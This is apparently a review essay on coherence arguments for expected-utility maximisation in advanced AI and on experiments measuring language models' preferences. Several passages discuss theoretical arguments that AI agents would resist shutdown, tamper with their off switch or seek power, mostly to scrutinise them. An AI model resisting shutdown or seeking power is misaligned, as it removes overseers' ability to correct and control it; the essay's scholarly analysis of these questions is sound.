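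Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the website Arbital. He asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics, and answers that several theorems with different assumptions all lead to it. He argues that an agent we can't view as maximising expected utility must be hurting itself somewhere.

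In full, the argument runs:

1. An agent that breaks the axioms will, in at least some situations, make choices that leave it worse off by its own preferences.
2. Capable agents won't have flaws like that, because they, their developers or their competitors will have got rid of them.
3. So capable agents will obey the axioms.
4. By the vNM theorem, they will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

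People who use the argument often add a fifth step, that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

### One cent per trade

The standard argument for step 1 is the money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and a dollar, and a trader offers it swaps at one cent each.

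| Trade | Fruit it now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | $1.00 |
| Apple for quince | Quince | $0.99 |
| Quince for pear | Pear | $0.98 |
| Pear for apple | Apple | $0.97 |

After 33 rounds, it has the apple it started with and one cent.

The pump works only if the agent cares about fruit and money, doesn't enjoy the swapping, would pay at least a cent for each swap, and considers each offer without looking ahead. Suppose instead that it knows there will be three offers and that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one. It can then reason backwards. If it ever holds the pear, it will pay to get the apple, so accepting the pear means ending up with an apple. It prefers a quince to an apple, so it will refuse the second offer, which is the pear. The first offer therefore amounts to a quince for one cent, which it accepts. It has bought something it prefers to what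 it had, even though its preferences are still circular.

A similar money pump works on people who violate the independence axiom. Suppose someone, like most people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers the $4,000 gamble when both probabilities are divided by four. She spins a wheel that gives her a 25% chance of reaching a prize. A lever sets the prize to either the certain $3,000 or the gamble, and it is currently set to the $3,000.

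Before the spin, she prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, so she pays a cent to move the lever. If the wheel stops her, she has lost a cent. If it lets her through, she now prefers the certain $3,000 and pays another cent to move the lever back. Either way, she would have won the same amount without paying anything if she had left the lever alone.

She too can avoid losing money by thinking ahead. If she foresees that she will move the lever back, she won't pay to move it in the first place. She could also decide before the spin to leave the lever on the $4,000 gamble, and stick to that. Neither solution requires her to obey the independence axiom. A capable agent is more likely than most to think ahead, so pumps that only work on short-sighted agents are weak evidence that capable agents will come to obey the axioms. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for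 agents that know every offer in advance.

### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

Dutch books are the equivalent of money pumps for beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather.

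The Dutch book theorem shows that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent's bets if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A second version applies to how the agent updates its beliefs on new evidence. Neither version restricts what the agent may want, and both assume that it will bet at prices that match its beliefs and will accept any set of bets if each seems fair on its own.

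The complete class theorem covers actions as well. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose a walker's utilities are as follows:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 6 |
| Heavy raincoat | 7 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella dominates taking the raincoat, but doesn't dominate taking neither, and taking neither doesn't dominate it. Taking the umbrella maximises expected utility if the chance of rain is above one in three, and taking neither does if the chance is below that. In general, according to the theorem, the undominated policies are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every state a probability above zero.

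This is closer to what step 1 needs, since the theorem connects loss with expected utility. The theorem also requires that the agent be able to randomise between policies. More importantly, the numbers in the table are already utilities. To write them down, we had to assume that the walker can compare any two results and that her comparisons don't loop, which are two of the axioms we were trying to establish.

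### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley argues that none of these results proves that an agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, though people cite them for that claim. His list also includes two theorems related to the vNM theorem, one by Savage and one by Bolker and Jeffrey, and Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from conditions on degrees of belief.

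| Result | Does it involve loss? | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| vNM, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | No | That breaking the axioms costs the agent anything |
| Cox | No | Anything about preferences |
| Dutch books | Yes | Anything about preferences |
| Complete class | Yes | Completeness and transitivity |

Money-pump arguments show that an agent can lose money by violating the axioms, but only given extra premises about how the agent deals with a series of offers. Thornley thinks one of these premises is doubtful in the argument for the completeness axiom.

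An agent that lacks a strict preference between two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. Completeness allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps. Thornley distinguishes the two by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after we add a dollar to the egg.

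A forced choice doesn't reveal whether the agent was indifferent between the options or had a gap in its preferences, which weakens the usual reply that the agent has to choose something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related criticism of how developers collect data for aligning AI with human values. Developers generally ask people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that the answers aren't comparable, so a fully rational person may appear to make errors.

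### The egg and the album

Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has a preferential gap between B and both A and A-minus. It starts with A, and a trader makes it two offers.

1. Swap A for B. The agent doesn't prefer A, so it may accept.
2. Swap B for A-minus. The agent doesn't prefer B, so it may accept again.

If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar, although it could have kept both. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. Unlike in the fruit pump, the agent could refuse either offer without going against any of its preferences.

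Thornley therefore gives the agent a rule that it never takes an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent refuses A-minus and keeps B, the album. It hasn't lost anything by its own preferences, because it never preferred A to B.

The rule would harm the agent if it sometimes forced the agent to take something worse. For example, the agent might give up A and then find that its only choices are A-minus and a broken egg, both of which the rule forbids. But an agent that knows the coming offers, thinks ahead and has transitive strict preferences would not give up A in this case, because everything it could get afterwards is worse. Such an agent always has at least one permitted option that doesn't go against its preferences.

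In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson offers a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences compel each step. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and not on what it gave up earlier. Under that principle, the agent with the album may take A-minus, since A is no longer available. Philosophers can argue about whether rational agents should ignore the past in this way, but using the argument to predict how AI will behave also requires assuming that capable agents will ignore it. An agent that follows Thornley's rule takes the past into account, and has good reason to, because doing so keeps it from ending up with A-minus after giving up A.

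Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley concludes that they fail if completeness does. The fruit pump avoids this problem because its agent has a preference between every pair of fruits, but its simple form works only against agents that don't think ahead.

### Is the objection only about a word?

Several commenters on the post disliked its title. One compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because real elections don't meet all of their assumptions. The vNM theorem is about coherence in an ordinary sense, and it remains relevant even if it doesn't apply to every AI system. This is a fair objection to the title, but step 1 still needs an argument.

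The same commenter doubted that anyone believes AI must satisfy the axioms everywhere, since a very powerful system could violate them in one tiny case that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The agent with the album is a counterexample because nobody can exploit it, even in principle, as long as it knows what offers are coming.

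Others argued that an agent following the rule only appears to have incomplete preferences. Once it has swapped A for B and refused A-minus, an observer can model it with a utility function that ranks B at least as high as A. Each further choice fills in another missing ranking, until the agent looks like an ordinary maximiser. These commenters think that if decision theory is only about behaviour, then behaving like a maximiser is all it means to have complete preferences.

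We can fit a complete ranking to the agent's choices afterwards, but that ranking wouldn't have helped us predict the first swap, of A for B. Another copy of the same agent might have kept A, and we would then have ranked A at least as high as B. So the model fits both copies after the fact, and its forecasts improve only as the agent's earlier choices leave it less freedom in later ones.

### Committees that can veto

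John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, had described a different agent with incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?* The agent keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and won't swap it for the other. No utility function over toppings describes this, but a committee does. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and they approve a trade only if neither loses by it. Nobody can money-pump such a committee, because approved trades can never leave any member worse off.

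Wentworth shows that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. His main real example is a financial market. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalls wanting to model a market as a single maximiser but finding that economists had proved this impossible in general, even for ideal markets that nobody can extract money from. The trades a market will accept depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, and that distribution can change while prices stay the same.

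The committee avoids losses, but it can miss gains. Suppose the agent with the egg and the dollar could swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg and two dollars. A committee that refuses the first swap never gets the extra dollar. Thornley gives this as the drawback of Wentworth's policy. Thornley's own rule at least allows the first swap.

Wentworth later came to think that missed gains like these would push a committee towards complete preferences, because its members could sign contracts with each other. Suppose that tomorrow the pizza committee will get one of two equally likely offers: three slices of pepperoni for one of mushroom, or three slices of mushroom for one of pepperoni. Whichever offer comes, one member will veto it. But if they agree today to accept either offer, each member has an even chance of gaining three favourite slices or losing one. That is an average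 gain of one slice each, so both should sign. From then on, the committee acts as if it were maximising the total number of slices.

A contract like this requires members who can bind themselves and who know roughly what offers to expect. Strangers in a market may be unable to make one, but it might be much easier for the parts of a single AI system. Markets without utility functions are therefore only weak evidence about what advanced AI will be like.

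### Does planning ahead complete the preferences?

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes the claim, which it attributes to Wentworth and David Lorell, that gaps in an agent's preferences lead it to play dominated strategies. It proposes a rule for choosing whole plans. At each point, the agent picks any plan acceptable to it that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and that this also holds under uncertainty if the agent plans by reasoning backwards.

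The pizza offers show how this could work without contracts. The agent has four plans, and the table gives the average change in the number of slices for each.

| Plan | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept either offer | +1 | +1 |
| Accept only the offer of pepperoni | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the offer of mushroom | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The agent won't refuse both offers, because accepting either one is better in every respect. It may pick any of the other three plans, because none of them beats another on both toppings. It therefore avoids the missed gain without deciding how many mushrooms a given amount of pepperoni is worth.

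However, each of the three plans matches what some ordinary maximiser would do. For example, someone who valued pepperoni more than three times as highly as mushroom would accept only the offer of pepperoni. Once the agent has picked a plan, it will act just like the matching maximiser. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict where the mule will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay, because it could equally well have gone to the water. Petersen also considers agents that don't know what options lie ahead, and proves a limit on how many of their preference gaps repeated choices can close.

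Wentworth replied that, for safety, he cares about what the agent does after it picks a plan. If it picks one in which nobody presses its off switch, it may defend that plan as strongly as an agent that had preferred it from the start. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this.

Thornley's interest in completeness comes from this shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his result about an agent that has transitive preferences, reasons backwards, and cares about the effects of tampering with its off switch but not about the tampering itself. Under these and a few other assumptions, the agent will influence the switch in whichever direction it prefers. Many agents could do more good by their own standards if they kept running, so many would prevent shutdown. An agent with complete preferences would leave the switch alone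 only if it were exactly indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, and any small advantage to either would end that indifference. A preferential gap can withstand small advantages, like the extra dollar with the egg.

### What the avoidance rule costs

An agent that follows Thornley's rule has to remember what it has turned down. An AI agent that keeps no record between sessions couldn't, so a trader could exploit it by spreading the two swaps over two sessions. The agent also has to know what offers are coming. If offers arrive at random, it may give up A for a chance of something incomparable and then find that only A-minus is left. Critics think it would have to complete its preferences in advance to avoid this. Thornley responds that an agent with complete preferences can also gamble and end up with less than it could have had.

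A rule about which trades to accept is also little help if the agent can't refuse. One commenter pointed out that a sheep can't turn down a wolf's offer to eat it.

Complete preferences require an agent to compare every possible pair of outcomes, which takes a lot of computation. An AI that learns its values from people may also learn the gaps in their preferences. Developers might even want some gaps, for example in a system meant to do nothing in situations unlike its training. The main reason to rule out agents with incomplete preferences had been the claim that they must be easy to exploit. That claim has not held up, but the dispute over completeness doesn't settle whether capable agents will have complete preferences.

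### Will AI avoid exploitation?

Step 2 can fail even if step 1 is true. The philosopher Adam Bales examines both steps in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (listed under 2025 on PhilPeople). He accepts that there are money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but points out that nobody has found one for continuity.

The case closest to a guaranteed loss involves an agent that regards some outcome as infinitely bad. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of that outcome, a 0.1% chance, or any smaller chance. Each penny buys a lower risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss, though its choices may seem foolish. An AI that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would behave like this, and it isn't obvious that greater capability would change that preference.

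On step 2, Bales accepts that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent and that this will tend to make the systems harder to exploit, but he doubts that it will make them impossible to exploit. A weakness does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can. People are also usually exploited through lies, threats or a trader's better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against any of these.

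*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a setting where exploitation would be more practical. When a language model makes purchases for someone, a seller who finds a cycle in its choices could exploit the cycle to take that person's money repeatedly. The seller could run through many offers quickly and test a copy of a widely used model beforehand. But the customer bears the loss, so any pressure to remove the cycle would come from customers and developers, not from the model's own interests.

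Making the system fully immune also takes effort that developers could instead put into improving its knowledge of finance, which might protect it better. An agent that distinguishes many possible states of the world can at best approximate the maximisation of expected utility, because exact maximisation is computationally intractable.

Bales argues that an incoherent AI may not want a coherent successor. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can design its own replacement. A replacement with transitive preferences must drop at least one of these preferences. If the replacement prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

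He also points to company boards. They face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. Either the cycles do little harm in practice or voting has advantages that make up for them. This evidence is only suggestive, because a board can't redesign itself as easily as an AI developer can retrain a model, and changing how a board votes may be illegal or politically impossible.

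Bales ends up with a weaker version of step 3, which is that AI systems will tend to come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations they often face or where somebody could plausibly exploit them.

### A pressure towards coherence

Grace also argues that capable agents will tend to become coherent, though this is not guaranteed. This could happen because an agent may have a reason to sort out its preferences, its makers may have a reason to do so for it, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

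Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership with classes it can't attend, $1 more than the basic membership. If the assistant is actually driven by a desire for gym access, better memberships and money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money it wants and has a reason to change. This is true even though an outside observer could always invent a utility function that favours this exact series of purchases.

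Coherence arguments can put pressure on the combination of an agent's behaviour and its internal motives. This partly answers the complaint that the arguments are trivial because any behaviour fits some utility function, but it assumes that the agent contains something that represents value. If an AI has habits but nothing like preferences, the pressure may not apply, though its makers may still want to stop it from wasting their money.

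According to AI Impacts, an agent will correct its inconsistent preferences only if it can detect the inconsistency and change those preferences, and if the likely loss is large enough to justify the effort. The agent must also respond to the loss by becoming more consistent. It could instead conclude that losing three cents is fine, since it willingly agreed to each of the three trades.

The pressure to obey the axioms can therefore be very weak. Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices after having hundreds of thousands of years to evolve out of them. AI developers can retrain a model in far less time, so the human example may understate how fast an AI could change. But nobody has established by argument alone how strong the pressure is.

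### From the axioms to goals

Even if a capable agent obeys the axioms, the fifth step doesn't follow. Shah's twitching robot obeys them without trying to achieve anything, so coherence alone gives no reason to expect that an AI will gather resources or resist shutdown.

Grace accepts the logic but thinks it ignores which outcomes are likely. An inconsistent agent that reforms will probably become a more consistent version of itself. If it values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls, it is likely to settle on about twelve and unlikely to start preferring one exact sequence of swaps. The more consistent agent also wastes less, so it has more effect on the world. Grace compares the inconsistent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different aims, each undoing the last one's work.

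This seems right for an agent that already wants things like money or red balls. The argument then starts from those goals, and coherence only makes the agent better at pursuing them. If we don't know whether an AI has goals about the world, we can't find out from the axioms.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why an AI might see human control as a disadvantage, openly assumes that the agent has goals and treats goal-directedness as the property that matters most. It separately assumes the vNM independence axiom and several other conditions, because goal-directedness alone doesn't justify adding and subtracting expected values.

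Another approach is to ask what most possible goals would lead an agent to do. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind about power-seeking. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down or keep running, and if it keeps running it can reach any of three other outcomes. If we assign four different values to the four outcomes at random, three-quarters of the possible utility functions favour staying on.

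*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three challenges to using such results as a forecast. First, the results support a claim about avoiding shutdown, which is narrower than the claim that an AI would pursue its goals catastrophically. Second, feasible technical measures might remove the threat. Third, what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has. In the simplified case, developers don't draw the four values at random. If they have trained the agent to value shutting down when asked, the other arrangements don't matter. We need to know how the training went wrong if it failed, and counting arrangements can't show us that.

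Four examples show that obeying the axioms, having goals about the world, and being predictable are separate properties of an agent.

| Agent | Obeys the axioms? | Has goals about the world? | Can we predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that always twitches | Yes, for a utility over histories | No | Yes |
| Agent that follows a random table of actions | Yes, for a utility over histories | No | Only if we have the table |
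| Pizza committee without contracts | No, its preferences are incomplete | Yes | Yes, if we know what each member wants |
| Chess program far stronger than us | Yes, if it always plays to win | Yes, about the board | We can predict that it will win, but not its moves |

Failing to satisfy the axioms doesn't make an agent safe. If both members of the committee wanted to stop people from switching the system off, they would agree to every step that prevented a shutdown. Thornley makes the general point that an agent can be dangerous even if no utility function represents it.

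To predict the chess program's victory, we had to know that its goal was to win. Bales similarly concludes that expected utility theory becomes informative about advanced AI only once we have some independent knowledge of what the system values. He suggests getting this knowledge by studying current training methods, or by arguing that successful agents are likely to have fairly simple utility functions. He also suspects that it might be more useful than the expected-utility model itself.

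## Do language models have preferences that fit a utility function?

Coherence arguments are mostly about AI systems that don't exist yet, but researchers can already test language models on the same axioms. Language models are in some ways easier to test than animals, because they don't get full or tired, and researchers can ask every question in a fresh conversation and, for some models, see the exact probability of each answer. But a model will answer almost any question, whether or not it has anything like a preference.

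### From answers to a scale

Developers train models to avoid taking sides, so models often hedge when asked what they value. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, explains that forcing a model to choose between two options avoids this hedging.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices to measure language models' preferences over 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. They gave the model most prompts ten times, because its answers can vary, and also swapped the order of the outcomes. They then calculated how often it chose each outcome in a pair, for example the kayak 84% of the time.

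They then fitted a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next. In their version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k.

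Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then gives an 84% chance of choosing the best over the middle one, 84% for the middle one over the worst, and 98% for the best over the worst. A language model that chose the best over the worst only 60% of the time would not fit these numbers. Mazeika and colleagues used a more lenient measure of accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the model chose the predicted option more than half the time, so 60% would still count as a success.

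### Larger models fit better

Mazeika and colleagues report testing 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, though their appendix lists 33 models. The most capable included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to choose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes that seemed close in utility.

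The share of triples of options that formed preference cycles fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the expected-utility formula requires.

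The most widely discussed result concerned the value of lives in different countries. The researchers fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to GPT-4o's utilities for saving N people from each country, and found that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this ratio from the fitted curves rather than asking GPT-4o for it. Such ratios are sensitive to small errors. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in b makes ten lives in one country equal to one in the other, and an error of 0.7 in that gap doubles or halves the ratio.

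To check that wording wasn't driving the results, they repeated the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typos, with different labels, and after long passages of programming work. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. But every check used the same kind of question, a forced choice between two described outcomes.

Other researchers have repeated the method on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and correctly predicted 94% of choices not used in the fit. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios. Only 0.22% of sampled triples formed cycles, and the fitted utilities matched 93% of the choices, though these included the choices used to fit them.

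Many of Autenrieth's pairs were probably easy to choose between. A third of the scenarios followed a teaching principle, a third went against one and a third were neutral, so a model could decide two-thirds of the pairs just by ranking those three groups. Some of the worms' choices were probably easy too, since they were between a strong and a weak dose of the same smell.

### Always answering "A"

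When GPT-4o has no clear preference between two outcomes, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither". They found that utility models fit much better after averaging over both orders, which turns these answers into a 50–50 split.

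The interpretation is plausible, but a better fit is only indirect evidence for it. A more direct test would be to improve one outcome slightly, as is done to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. An indifferent model should choose the improved outcome whether it is listed as "A" or "B". If it still answers "A" in both cases, either it has a preferential gap or the letter affects its answer more than the improvement does.

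How researchers handle the order of options can also change how coherent a model looks. If a model always picks the option listed first, averaging over both orders will make it seem indifferent between all the options. If researchers instead show each pair once, with the two options in random order, the model's choices will look like coin tosses, and about a quarter of triples of options will form cycles.

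In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and showed the options in a single random order. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable models produced fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models most prone to choosing by position). For workplace tasks, removing such models left a correlation of only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no trend. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for predicting what a model will do with one particular prompt, but the unfiltered results are less useful for finding out whether the model ranks the options themselves.

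### A utility function inside every prompt

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster show that any single answer from a language model fits a random-utility model exactly. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token i a score uᵢ, called a logit, and picks token i with probability

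P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. We would get the same probabilities by adding random noise of a certain shape to each score, scaled by τ, and always taking the token with the highest total. For example, if "A" scores 2, "B" scores 1 and the temperature is 1, the model is e (about 2.7) times as likely to answer "A" as "B".

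So within one prompt, every network has a utility function by construction, even an untrained one. Like the function that gave X one utility when the alternative was Y and another when it was Z, this function would fit any choices, so it doesn't predict which ones the model will make. It becomes informative only if an option's utility stays the same when the prompt changes.

Buchanan and Foster tested this by having twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Seven were open-weight models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Every model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table gives some of the results, where a perfect score is 1.

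| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95 on transitivity. The test covered only triples in which the model chose X over Y and Y over Z, so a model choosing at random would score 0.5. All twelve also preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. But when both options were the same portfolio, most models chose the option labelled with a particular letter nearly every time. This is harmless by itself, because the buyer gets the same portfolio either way.

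The weakest result overall was for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change, so a model whose odds fall from 99:1 to 33:1 scores 0.5 even though it still favours the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, which matters mainly when two options are close.

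The IIA score also penalises decisive models. One extra point of value changed Gemma 4's logits almost 40 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's, so the same small shift in value would change Gemma 4's odds much more. Part of the gap between the two models' scores, 0.122 and 0.920, may therefore reflect Gemma 4's greater decisiveness.

With only two portfolios on offer, a simple formula predicts the choices well:

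V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Suppose a cautious portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. With the β of 0.003 estimated for Qwen 3 (14B), the cautious portfolio is worth 5.6 and the risky one 7.9, so the formula predicts that Qwen will choose the risky one. With GPT-4o's β of 0.007, the cautious portfolio is worth 5.0 and the risky one 2.4, so GPT-4o should choose the cautious one. The formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps, but it fitted Claude 4.6 Sonnet's choices much less closely.

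Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with a β of 0.0045. From its choices between portfolios that weren't in the training data, they estimated a β of 0.00456.

### Reasoning and emotion

Asking for a single-letter answer is a narrow test of models that normally reason before answering. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning improved compliance with the four vNM axioms in several model families. Without reasoning, models often failed even basic requirements, and the researchers concluded that estimating utilities for such models makes little sense. They therefore ran most of their later tests on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model.

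When offered a choice between a guaranteed sum and a gamble, Qwen3-4B switched to the gamble almost exactly where its average payoff exceeded the guaranteed sum. Unlike most people, it also weighted probabilities close to their stated values. So under a neutral prompt, a very simple utility function, the amount of money, predicts its choices between gambles with known probabilities.

That changed when the researchers prompted the model to feel an emotion. With even mild fear it almost never gambled, however good the odds, and with anger it sometimes gambled when the average payoff was lower than the guaranteed sum. They also added a pattern associated with an emotion to the model's internal activity. This gave smaller and less reliable shifts, and the model still responded to the size of the payoffs.

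Emotional prompts seem both to shift a model's preferences and to make its choices somewhat less consistent. Stronger emotional steering changed the model's attitude to risk a great deal but only modestly lowered its compliance with the axioms. A utility function measured under a neutral prompt would therefore predict the model's choices badly under a frightening prompt, although a different function may fit those choices fairly well.

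### Moral trade-offs

Unlike choices about risk and return, moral choices give a model no numbers to work with. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues asked models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. They tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all run without reasoning.

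In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers a model considered more likely fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Random answers would fit one in about 1 in 400 sets, so the models' choices had some structure. But the preferences were usually weak. The model gave at least 90% probability to every answer the ranking implied in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings, which would suit a model whose weighting of values varies, fitted only 13 sets.

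Swapping the order of the two situations also changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For one set of situations, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other. The rankings also varied across levels of severity, but that is less worrying because the situations themselves were different.

When the researchers averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. Averaging can create an order that no set contains, as a made-up example with three violations shows. The percentages show how often a model judges the first violation to be worse.

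| Choice | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Y over Z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| X over Z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Both sets contain a cycle, but the averages rank X above Y above Z. Averaging over both orders of a forced choice, as *Utility Engineering* does, could hide cycles in the same way. Average preferences can still predict a model's average behaviour over many prompts, just as group averages did for worms, but they may be a poor guide to the answer a particular user gets.

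### Training models to be consistent

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using representation theorems to test and train language models. A representation theorem states that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some utility function, set of probabilities or combination of the two would produce them. Researchers can therefore check whether a model's answers are consistent by testing them against the axioms, without knowing the right answers or asking people to rate them.

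The test for beliefs checks whether a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against the model, which is a set of bets that guarantees the bookmaker a profit. Andrews would use that profit per dollar at stake as a training penalty, so that the model learns to give consistent probabilities. For choices under a budget, he suggests a penalty based on Afriat's index. A third test checks whether any single combination of beliefs and utilities would produce the model's choices between investments.

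Models have done well on easy versions of the budget test. Andrews describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's index in four domains, higher than people in comparable experiments. The study used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Later work he cites found that giving a model the role of an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices considerably less consistent. Andrews recommends testing beliefs and budget choices within one role at a time, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should be consistent across roles.

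A model could also eliminate the budget penalty without learning anything useful, by always splitting its money equally between the two goods. Andrews accepts that a consistent model may have terrible beliefs and values, and proposes adding the penalties to other kinds of training.

### Do models act on these preferences?

Most of these tests record a model's stated choice without carrying it out. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in detailed scenarios, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes the gap as substantial. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were still hypothetical, so the models never acted on their choices.

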